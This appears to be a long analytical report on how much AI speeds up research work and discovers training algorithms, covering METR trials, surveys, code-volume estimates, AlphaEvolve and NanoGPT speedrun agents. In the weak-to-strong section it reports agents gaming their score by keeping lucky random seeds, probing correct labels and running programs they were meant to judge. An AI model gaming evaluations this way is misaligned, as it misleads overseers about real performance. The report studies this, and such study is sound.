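Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The four hours of coding now take 24 minutes, so the whole day's work takes 4.4 hours. If she spends the 3.6 hours saved on the same mix of work, she gets 8/4.4, or about 1.8 times, as much done. Even if coding took no time, she could get at most twice as much done.

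But code now takes much less time to write, so she will probably write more of it. If she still codes for four hours a day, she produces ten times as much code and the same amount of everything else. How much more useful work she gets done depends on how valuable the extra code is to her. In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) uses a simple rule in which the value of a day is the square root of the product of the two kinds of work. By that rule, ten times as much code gives an uplift of √10, or about 3.2.

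Without AI, her new day's work would take 44 hours (40 for the code and four for the rest), or 5.5 times as long as her actual day.

| Quantity | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed-up on one coding task | 10 |
| Volume of code | 10 |
| Hours saved on the old day's work | 3.6 of 8 |
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.8 |
| Uplift in value | 3.2 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 5.5 |

The last three names are METR's, and under some simplifying assumptions they always come in this order:

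uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that has become faster. The last is too high because it counts all the new code at the hours it would have taken before, which the researcher would never have spent. Economists set lower and upper bounds on changes in the cost of living in the same way. Labour uplift, the middle quantity, is the hardest to measure because it depends on the value of the work as well as the hours spent.

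Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that the order holds if people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly, and if doubling every kind of work doubles the total value. If people are wrong about where AI helps them, the order can reverse.

The upper two figures differ most for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick to do. One of the two economists began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each would once have taken him months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him.

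### The trial with early-2025 tools

The best-known measurement of uplift is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. They completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so developers could not skew the comparison by using AI only for easier tasks. When they used AI, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

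Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown was measured with old tools and developers who knew their code unusually well, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers in late 2026. The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by roughly half. That error is more relevant than the slowdown, because many later estimates depend on what people believe about their own speed.

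### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

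A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. If the developer submits all ten, the trial will show that AI cuts the total time by 26%, from 40 hours to 29.5. If the developer withholds the three that AI speeds up, because they would be painful to do without it, the trial will show no effect.

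*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tests how far selection could have distorted the trial's data. The overall speed-up in the trial was about 6%, and assumptions that deliberately lean towards high speed-ups raise it to about 20%. Even at 20%, the average developer would be far short of twice as fast. This estimate might not cover the heaviest users of AI, who were the most likely not to take part.

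Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to define, since many developers worked on something else while an agent ran. One developer completed none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless interprets the data as a sign that recent models materially speed up developers. This interpretation relies on the interviews and the likely direction of the selection bias, because both confidence intervals are consistent with no effect.

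METR is therefore changing the design. It could run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But even more developers might then refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

### Estimates from transcripts

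Researchers can use the records that agents keep of their work to estimate time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One model summarised the transcripts, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts of the work that succeeded. METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message.

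The ratio of the two times ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person. The study treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on uplift. The AI judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates that staff made for comparison, but were longer in most cases. The ratio was also inflated by "Cadillac tasks", which staff would not have done without AI. In one set of eight code changes by a single staff member, these tasks accounted for about 47% of the estimated manual time.

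Transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Suppose a researcher spends four hours with Claude Code at a fourfold time saving and four hours in meetings. The study puts the total uplift at 2.5, because these eight hours of work would have taken 20 without AI. Adding the meetings back corrects only part of the overstatement, because 2.5 is still the uplift on new tasks. If the researcher also spent half the day coding before AI, uplift on old tasks is 1.6, and uplift in value by the square-root rule is 2.

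The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Developers in METR's trials worked on one task at a time, so the trials may have missed a real benefit of running agents in parallel. But the extra tasks may also have been less valuable, and it is impossible to tell from the transcripts which effect is larger.

Epoch AI similarly used AI judges to estimate the human effort behind the code of OpenAI's Codex. It also treats the result as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

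### What researchers report

Anthropic has asked its staff about their productivity several times, and the answers have risen steeply.

| Period | Who answered | Reported multiple |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.2 (average) |
| August 2025 | The same 132 | 1.5 (average) |
| Early 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | 2 (median) |
| March 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview | 130 staff on research teams | 4 (median) |
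| Autumn 2026, with internal models | Staff, informally | About 12 |

The surveys asked different questions. In August 2025, staff said that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not otherwise have happened, and Anthropic (2025) listed "nice-to-have tools" among the examples. The gain they reported was roughly in line with a 67% rise in merged code changes per engineer, but both figures can include such extra tasks. The March 2026 poll asked only about the kinds of project people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude many of those tasks. Anthropic still expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x.

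The figure of 12 is harder to interpret because Cotra describes it as coming from informal self-reports. She finds it surprisingly close to the uplift of around 10 that she infers from the overall pace of progress. But staff may have been estimating how much longer their present work would take without AI, which measures uplift on new tasks. In the example of the researcher who codes for half the day, an answer of 12 in this sense would mean that AI made coding 23 times as fast and that the uplift in value was about 4.8.

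METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside the frontier laboratories, between February and April 2026 to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Respondents estimated how many months the last month's work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire. The second number should be larger, because people in a team get in each other's way, but it was not clearly larger, so respondents may have given the same rough guess for both.

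Several results suggest that even the value figures are too high. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, and METR suspects that knowing about the first trial made them more realistic. Respondents looking back put their March 2025 uplift at 1.3, but the trial under way then measured a slowdown in a different group of developers. Seven people gave answers of 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work.

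The sample is also far from random. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual staff.

### A survey used as safety evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a survey of 16 staff to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic asked staff whether the model could fully replace a researcher, not how much it increased their productivity, but most of METR's criticisms apply to both kinds of survey.

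The survey had only sixteen respondents, and its answer options were coarse. The lowest probability respondents could choose for replacement within three months was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40%, which would be alarming, would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may have nudged people towards low answers. Respondents could see from the title and opening line that the survey would help decide whether the model required a stricter safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but people may find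 it harder to stick to an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in the first version of its review to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a no.

METR also doubted that the respondents were calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 30% chance would happen about 30% of the time. In its first trial, developers had badly misjudged the effect of AI even on tasks they had just finished. The survey asked respondents to forecast what a new model could do with better tools, which is harder.

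METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR based that view on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Respondents to this survey probably understated how much AI helps them, perhaps because the survey was framed around ruling out a danger. In productivity surveys, people tend to overstate their gains from AI.

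### Eight times as much code

Counting output avoids self-deception. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported in June 2026 that merged code per person had risen to eight times the old level, from 2.5 times in late 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write.

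Kwa's estimate of the labour uplift behind this rise starts from a standard economic formula for the value of research, *Y*, which depends on the amount of code *C* and the amount of other work *W*:

Y = C^β × W^(1−β)

*β* is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it to one half, roughly the median guess of the people Kwa asked. This turns the formula into the square-root rule from the earlier example. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

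This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. It also depends on a specific assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa relaxed this last assumption and found that it hardly affects the result.

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would have moved most of their time out of coding. To write eight times as much code in 17% of their time instead of 50%, they must have become 23 times as fast at coding, and the time this frees for other work gives an uplift of 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would instead spend 95% of their time coding. A speed-up of only 4.2 would then explain the eightfold rise, and the uplift would be 3.07. The data fully rule out only the case in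 which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, because researchers would then have had no reason to more than double their code.

The share of time spent on coding matters far more. With the same formula, a share of 30% gives an uplift of about 1.9 and a share of 70% gives about 4.3. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

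Kwa also considered whether the new code is as good as the old. If AI speeds up simple code much more than critical code, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level. The original uplift estimate of 2.8 rises to 3.2 if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

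Nate Rush, who helped run the first trial, thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value. With that increase, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of about 1.6.

Kwa infers that extra code must be valuable because researchers choose to write so much of it. One reader replied that researchers may write it because merged code is a visible sign of contribution, or because the company needs it for products such as Claude Code, which win customers without advancing research. Another reader, who builds software with agents, reported that their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

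A third reply proposed having AI delete as many useless lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. This would be a fairly easy way to measure wordiness, but it would miss programs that nobody needed, which matter at least as much to Rush's estimate. Neither of Rush's discounts is extreme, so an uplift above 1.5 in the spring of 2026 is a much safer inference from the eightfold figure than an uplift above 2.

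### Which way each method errs

| Method | Most recent result | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 4% to 18% less time per task, late 2025 | Too low | People withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most |
| Agent transcripts | 1.5 to 13 times, January 2026 | Too high | They cover only AI-assisted work, including tasks of little value |
| Survey about speed | 3 times, spring 2026 | Too high | People count tasks they would not have done without AI |
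| Survey about value | 1.4 to 2 times, spring 2026 | Probably too high | People misjudge what they would have achieved without AI |
| Raw count of code | 8 times, second quarter of 2026 | Far too high | Coding is only part of research, and lines vary in value |
| Uplift inferred from code | About 2.5 times, second quarter of 2026 | Uncertain | Padding raises it; AI's help with other work is missing from it |

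The results come from different people using different models, so averaging them would be meaningless. As agents improve, fewer people will be willing to work without them, so trials will understate uplift more. As code becomes easier to produce, more Cadillac tasks also become worth attempting, which widens the gap between how much faster people feel and how much more they achieve.

For Anthropic in the spring of 2026, uplift comes out at about 1.6 using Rush's discounts, and about 3.2 using Kwa's formula and assuming AI gives some help outside coding. Staff reported a median of 4, which is above that range, as one would expect of a self-report. The informal figure of 12 from the autumn reflects newer models, so real uplift had probably risen by then, but we can't tell by how much from self-reports alone. Anthropic could narrow the range by asking managers to judge the value of a random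 sample of merged code, and by recording how much time its researchers now spend on coding.

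## Algorithms discovered by AI

Faster researchers speed up AI progress only if their extra work leads to discoveries. AI can also make discoveries itself by finding better algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures such as a way to multiply matrices or a rule for adjusting a neural network during training.

An AI-driven algorithmic discovery must meet four conditions: the method is new, someone has checked that it works, AI supplied the decisive idea, and the method improves something that matters at the scale at which people use it. Many published claims meet only two or three.

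| Condition | What enters the count without it |
|---|---|
| The method is new | Tricks that other people published years ago |
| Someone has checked it | Lucky runs and gamed scores |
| AI supplied the decisive idea | Ideas that people had and AI only coded |
| It matters at working scale | Theorems with no use in training, and tricks that help only small models |

Requiring that results be new can change a count several times over. Google DeepMind tried its AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20% (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), so including the matches would make the count almost five times as high. Inside laboratories, the rule for crediting AI matters at least as much. Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, so if writing the code were enough for credit,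 nearly every improvement there would count as AI's.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve appeared in May 2025, and several open-source systems have since adopted similar methods. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, code that runs any version of the program and returns a score.

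One of AlphaEvolve's tasks involved a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles and works through them one at a time. With small tiles, the chip wastes time moving data, and tiles that are too large don't fit in its fast memory. Engineers had written a rule that picks a tile size for each matrix shape, and AlphaEvolve's task was to improve that rule.

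In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a program from its database and puts it into a prompt with other high-scoring programs and their scores. A language model then generates an edit, such as a new formula for the tile size. The evaluator runs the edited rule on real chips and times the kernel. AlphaEvolve then adds the new program and its score to the database. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps some because they are different, since a search that only refines its current best can get stuck.

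Two models wrote the programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer, better ones. To save compute, the evaluator can start each program on easy tests and run the harder ones only if it passes. Results were considerably worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the original program every time instead of improved versions. Results were also worse when they used only a small model, so the same loop should find more as models improve.

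The loop needs a score that a computer can calculate, so it cannot work on ideas that people have to test by hand. People still chose the kernel as a problem worth solving, so the search does not replace that part of research judgment.

### A 1% saving for Gemini

The new tiling rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule had, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve searched for the rule using half of the matrix shapes that Google had collected from the kernel's users, and Novikov and colleagues tested it on the other half, so the speed-up is not limited to the shapes used in the search. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, so it can't introduce mistakes in the arithmetic. Google has used the rule to train Gemini, and it meets all four conditions.

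Amdahl's law gives the share of training time that the kernel must take. If the kernel takes a share *p* and becomes *s* times as fast, total time falls by *p*(1 − 1/*s*). With a fall of 1% and *s* = 1.23:

p = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

The kernel therefore takes about 5% of training time, or about 4% (0.01/0.23) if "23% faster" means that it needs 23% less time. The 1% is also a rounded number that could stand for anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. On the central estimate, even a kernel that took no time would save only about 5% of training time.

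A 1% saving is a compute multiplier of about 1.01, so doubling efficiency would take 70 such savings. The labour saved may have been worth more. Tuning the kernel took days instead of months according to Novikov and colleagues, or days instead of weeks according to Google DeepMind (2025), and engineers have to repeat the job for each new kind of chip.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and it made an attention kernel 32% faster. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming chip, but Google would have had that improvement anyway, because other design tools independently detected the same flaw.

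The best-known result, a method AlphaEvolve found for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, did not contribute to these savings. It uses 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Language models use real numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so the published method would not make them faster. The rule for choosing tile sizes was more useful for AI training.

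### A learned rule for learning

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes in response to its experience. People have traditionally written these rules by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) describes DiscoRL, a system that learns the rule itself. Many agents learned in a wide range of environments, and the system used their combined experience to improve the update rule they all shared.

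The resulting rule beat every existing one on the Atari games, a standard test. Oh and colleagues found that it also worked on three sets of games outside its training, and that a version trained on more varied environments was stronger still. A lead across so many games is unlikely to be luck. The rule also relies on predictions that nobody designed, including some of large rewards.

DiscoRL therefore does well on novelty and checking. How much credit AI should get is less clear, because people designed the search and no language model proposed anything, although the machine did produce the content of the rule. The main doubt is about scale, because success in games doesn't show that the rule would help with the reinforcement learning that laboratories use to train language models.

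### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model must reach a fixed loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a factor of 31. Some of their ideas also work at larger scale. Muon, a contestant's new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's weights), was later used to help train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

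Agents entered the contest late. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested agents on reproducing 19 known records, and they struggled even with detailed hints. By March 2026, four of the 77 records were credited to an AI system and a person together. METR (2026) sorted all the records by how deep the idea behind each one was and where it came from. The times below come from the record history in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

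| AI system | Change | Record before and after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Distributed training and connections between layers | 159.4 to 157.5 seconds | 1.2% |
| Locus | A faster kernel for calculating the loss | 106.9 to 105.9 seconds | 0.9% |
| Aster | Kernels that read memory more efficiently | 92.1 to 91.7 seconds | 0.5% |
| Station | Higher minimum learning rate, short texts first | 91.0 to 89.8 seconds | 1.3% |

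METR classed none of the four as deep, and all of them imported or adapted existing ideas. Recent human records looked much the same, so four cases aren't enough to conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. Shallow ideas are also valuable, since shallow and moderate ones together account for a factor of about 21 out of the 31, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ones.

Gains this small depend on how and when they are measured. When the organisers changed how they timed runs in 2025, the same program's time rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds, a larger change than any of the four AI systems made. *Aster* (2026) reports a 1.6% improvement on a record of 96.8 seconds. By the time Aster's entry joined the official history, the record had already fallen to 92.1 seconds and the entry cut it by only 0.5%, probably because other contestants had already made part of the same saving.

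#### Longer runs without people

Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested agents on another track of the contest, in which entrants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimiser and a few settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in May and used about 14,000 chip-hours. The best public record at the start was 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

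The agents' 2% lead over people is impressive, but they seem to have used mostly familiar methods. PulseAugur's *AI agents set new records in nanoGPT training speedrun*, an AI-written summary of the experiment, says the agents were good at tuning and recombining methods but had few new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

In August, Prime Intellect ran a larger test with 153 runs across 18 models. The best result in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* was 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5, which closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published percentages imply that the starting point was about 3,290 steps and the human record about 2,600. People were ahead again, although they may have built on the agents' results from May or used agents themselves. Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in the first 24 hours but took more than a week to reach 2,726, so its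 progress slowed.

These results passed validation, and a gain of more than 500 steps is far too large to be noise. It is unknown whether the gain would hold at larger scale. The time per step also matters, because an optimiser that needs 10% fewer steps saves almost no time if each step takes 11% longer.

A person made the largest single gain in the main contest. In October 2026, Herman Brunborg cut the record by 83.2%, from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. All the earlier records since January 2025 had together cut it by 81.4%. Brunborg used idle processors to build a table of which words follow which phrases in 37 billion tokens of text, and gave the model the most likely next words as hints. The hints may help a frontier model much less, since a large model trained on far more text has already learned more phrases.

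### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on nanochat, a package for training small chat models. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. Karpathy called the system autoresearch.

With so many experiments, some of the 20 changes may have looked good by luck. Karpathy then applied all of them to a larger model, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That 11% saving is better evidence than the 20 separate results, because the changes had not been selected for their effect on the larger model. To be accepted into nanochat, an improvement must also work across models of different sizes. Even the larger model, however, was tiny compared with those of frontier laboratories.

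The agent's most interesting find was that nanochat's value embeddings had no regularisation. These embeddings are tables of learned numbers that feed into the model's attention, and regularisation is a standard technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha writes that skilled people had maintained the code for months without noticing the oversight. Station similarly discovered on the speedrun that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings. Regularisation is an old idea, so the first condition excludes Karpathy's example, but patient checking can still make a laboratory's training cheaper.

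### The weak-to-strong researcher

Anthropic gave its agents a problem from safety research. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, and researchers imitate this situation by having a weak model train a strong one. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the best possible score is 80%, then the PGR is 0.75.

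In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two researchers spend seven days tuning four published methods, which gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent methods, while the two people tuned existing ones.

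Some of the agents' methods seem new. One keeps a training example if the teacher gave the same label to examples with similar internal representations in the strong model. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

The agents also gamed the score in ways nobody had predicted. They tried many random seeds (the starting numbers that make otherwise identical runs differ) and kept the luckiest. They worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, according to its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

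The best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the leading ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the model's score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tried only one idea in a simple form, so others might do better, but so far the methods have been shown to work only on small models.

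### Agents inside the training run

By autumn 2026, some agents were redesigning training during the run. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang et al., 2026), an agent monitors training and rewrites the optimiser's code when, for instance, the loss suddenly jumps. On image and language tasks without a tuned training recipe, the agent did at least as well as the best off-the-shelf recipe. Frontier laboratories have tuned their recipes for years, so the gain there could be much smaller.

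The agent in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) has more freedom. It looks for what a network is failing to learn and can change the data, the training objective or the architecture during a run. doubleAI tried it on nanochat, so it is again unclear whether the approach works on larger models.

Work like this also makes it less clear what counts as a discovery. An optimiser that an agent writes for one run and then discards can save compute without leaving a method that others can use. An optimiser that also helps in the next run meets the definition more clearly.

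The strongest sign that AI ideas have been used at full scale comes from OpenAI's researchers, who said in the November interviews that Codex contributed ideas to the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. They did not publish the ideas or the size of the gains, so outsiders can't check whether the ideas were new or how much of them came from Codex.

### Three hard cases

#### A rediscovered trick

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions that were already published. These literature searches were useful but do not meet the novelty condition.

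Excluding old ideas can understate how fast AI improves. By METR's classification, imported ideas made the NanoGPT speedrun 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. An agent that searched the literature and tried the ideas in every relevant paper could speed up a laboratory considerably without discovering anything. Such gains belong in a measure of compute efficiency, and a laboratory could record them as AI's contribution, but they are not evidence that AI produces new ideas.

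#### A hundred gains of 0.1%

A hundred improvements of 0.1% each compound to a gain of about 10.5% (1.001^100 ≈ 1.105), close to what Karpathy's agent achieved with 20 changes. Small gains can compound to much more than that. Starting in January 2025, more than seventy speedrun records, most of which cut the time by less than 3%, together reduced it from 214 seconds to 67.6, a factor of 3.2.

It is hard to tell whether any of the hundred is real. Suppose the training time of identical runs has a standard deviation of 0.5%. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.7%, so an agent that keeps every change that looks at least 0.1% better will keep about 44% of the changes that do nothing. Confirming a 0.1% gain at two standard errors would take about 200 runs of each version, which would usually cost more than the gain is worth.

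The whole bundle is easy to test, because a 10% difference is about fourteen times the noise in a single comparison. A laboratory can therefore be confident in the total improvement without knowing which parts of the bundle contribute to it. The bundle should count as one 10% improvement. It should count as a discovery only if it contains a new idea, not just better settings.

#### Proofs that do not make training cheaper

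In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

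The proofs meet the conditions of novelty, checking and credit more clearly than anything on the speedrun, but neither makes a model cheaper to train. The Unique Games result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it. L = BPL concerns programs with very little memory, while training fills the memory of thousands of chips. Most of the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, such as new bounds on how densely spheres can pack, don't make training cheaper either.

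These proofs are therefore evidence of capability. A model that can invent a new construction in complexity theory may well be able to invent a new training method. That method would count as a discovery for AI research only after someone showed that it worked at scale.

### Count, size or share

The simplest way to score discoveries is to count them. METR's data include 46 speedrun records from the first AI-credited one onward, and AI contributed to four of them (9%). But a count treats a 0.5% gain and a 40% gain as equal, and a contestant can raise it by splitting one improvement into two submissions.

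The alternative is to add up the logarithms of the compute multipliers, so that successive gains sum to the total. By this measure, the same four records account for about 6% of the progress over those 46 records. The result depends heavily on rare large gains. If the period runs to October 2026, Brunborg's record alone accounts for more than half of the progress, and the four AI records' share falls to about 1%. The size of the gains is still the better guide to how much AI contributes, provided that all the multipliers were measured at a similar scale.

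For a frontier laboratory, the most informative figure would be AI's share of the improvements adopted in its next model, weighted by the size of each improvement. Adoption is a demanding test because a laboratory has good reason to check a method before using it in an expensive training run. But laboratories keep their lists of adopted improvements secret, because competitors could use them to train better models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a fairly typical example, reports that the company's recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of leading open-weight models, but this single total doesn't show how many ideas contributed to it or who had them.

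Public cases of AI-discovered algorithms are weak evidence of automated research because companies and researchers mostly report successes. METR (2026) warns of this bias and adds that it is hard to compare AI's contributions with the human effort behind similar gains. Even in the open speedrun, every AI record is also credited to a person, and METR could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed.

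Laboratories could report how much AI contributes to their algorithmic improvements without revealing their methods. For example, a company might report that AI first proposed 12 of the 40 changes in its latest model and that those 12 accounted for a fifth of the combined gain. An outside evaluator with access to the list could take a sample of the changes and check who proposed each one and how large its effect was in tests.

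## Compute efficiency: the same capability for less computation

Discoveries are hard to count and to credit, but together they should reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance. The reduction also reflects tuning, borrowed ideas and better training data, which a count of discoveries leaves out. Researchers measure the reduction with the compute multiplier, which is the computation once needed for a fixed level of performance divided by the computation needed now. TasteVal applied the multiplier to experiments, but most research on it concerns training.

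If the computation needed halves every eight months, it halves one and a half times a year, so efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. After two years the computation has halved three times, and a model that once took 10^24 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^23. Chan and colleagues would report this pace as a 65% reduction a year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency multipliers. Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, or about 200-fold in two years. A laboratory that still used its old methods would then need about 200 times its old training compute to match the new model. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about 39% of this growth (ln 2.8 / ln 14).

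### Retraining old and new methods

The cleanest estimates come from training models with old and new methods under the same conditions. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as a fixed target. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less computation to reach it, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Even this estimate depends on how long AlexNet was trained. Its training took 90 passes through the data, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

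Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They swapped individual components, such as the optimiser, between old and new versions, and most changes gave a multiplier below 2. They also compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A laboratory therefore has to test all its changes together to find their combined multiplier, rather than multiply the gains its teams report.

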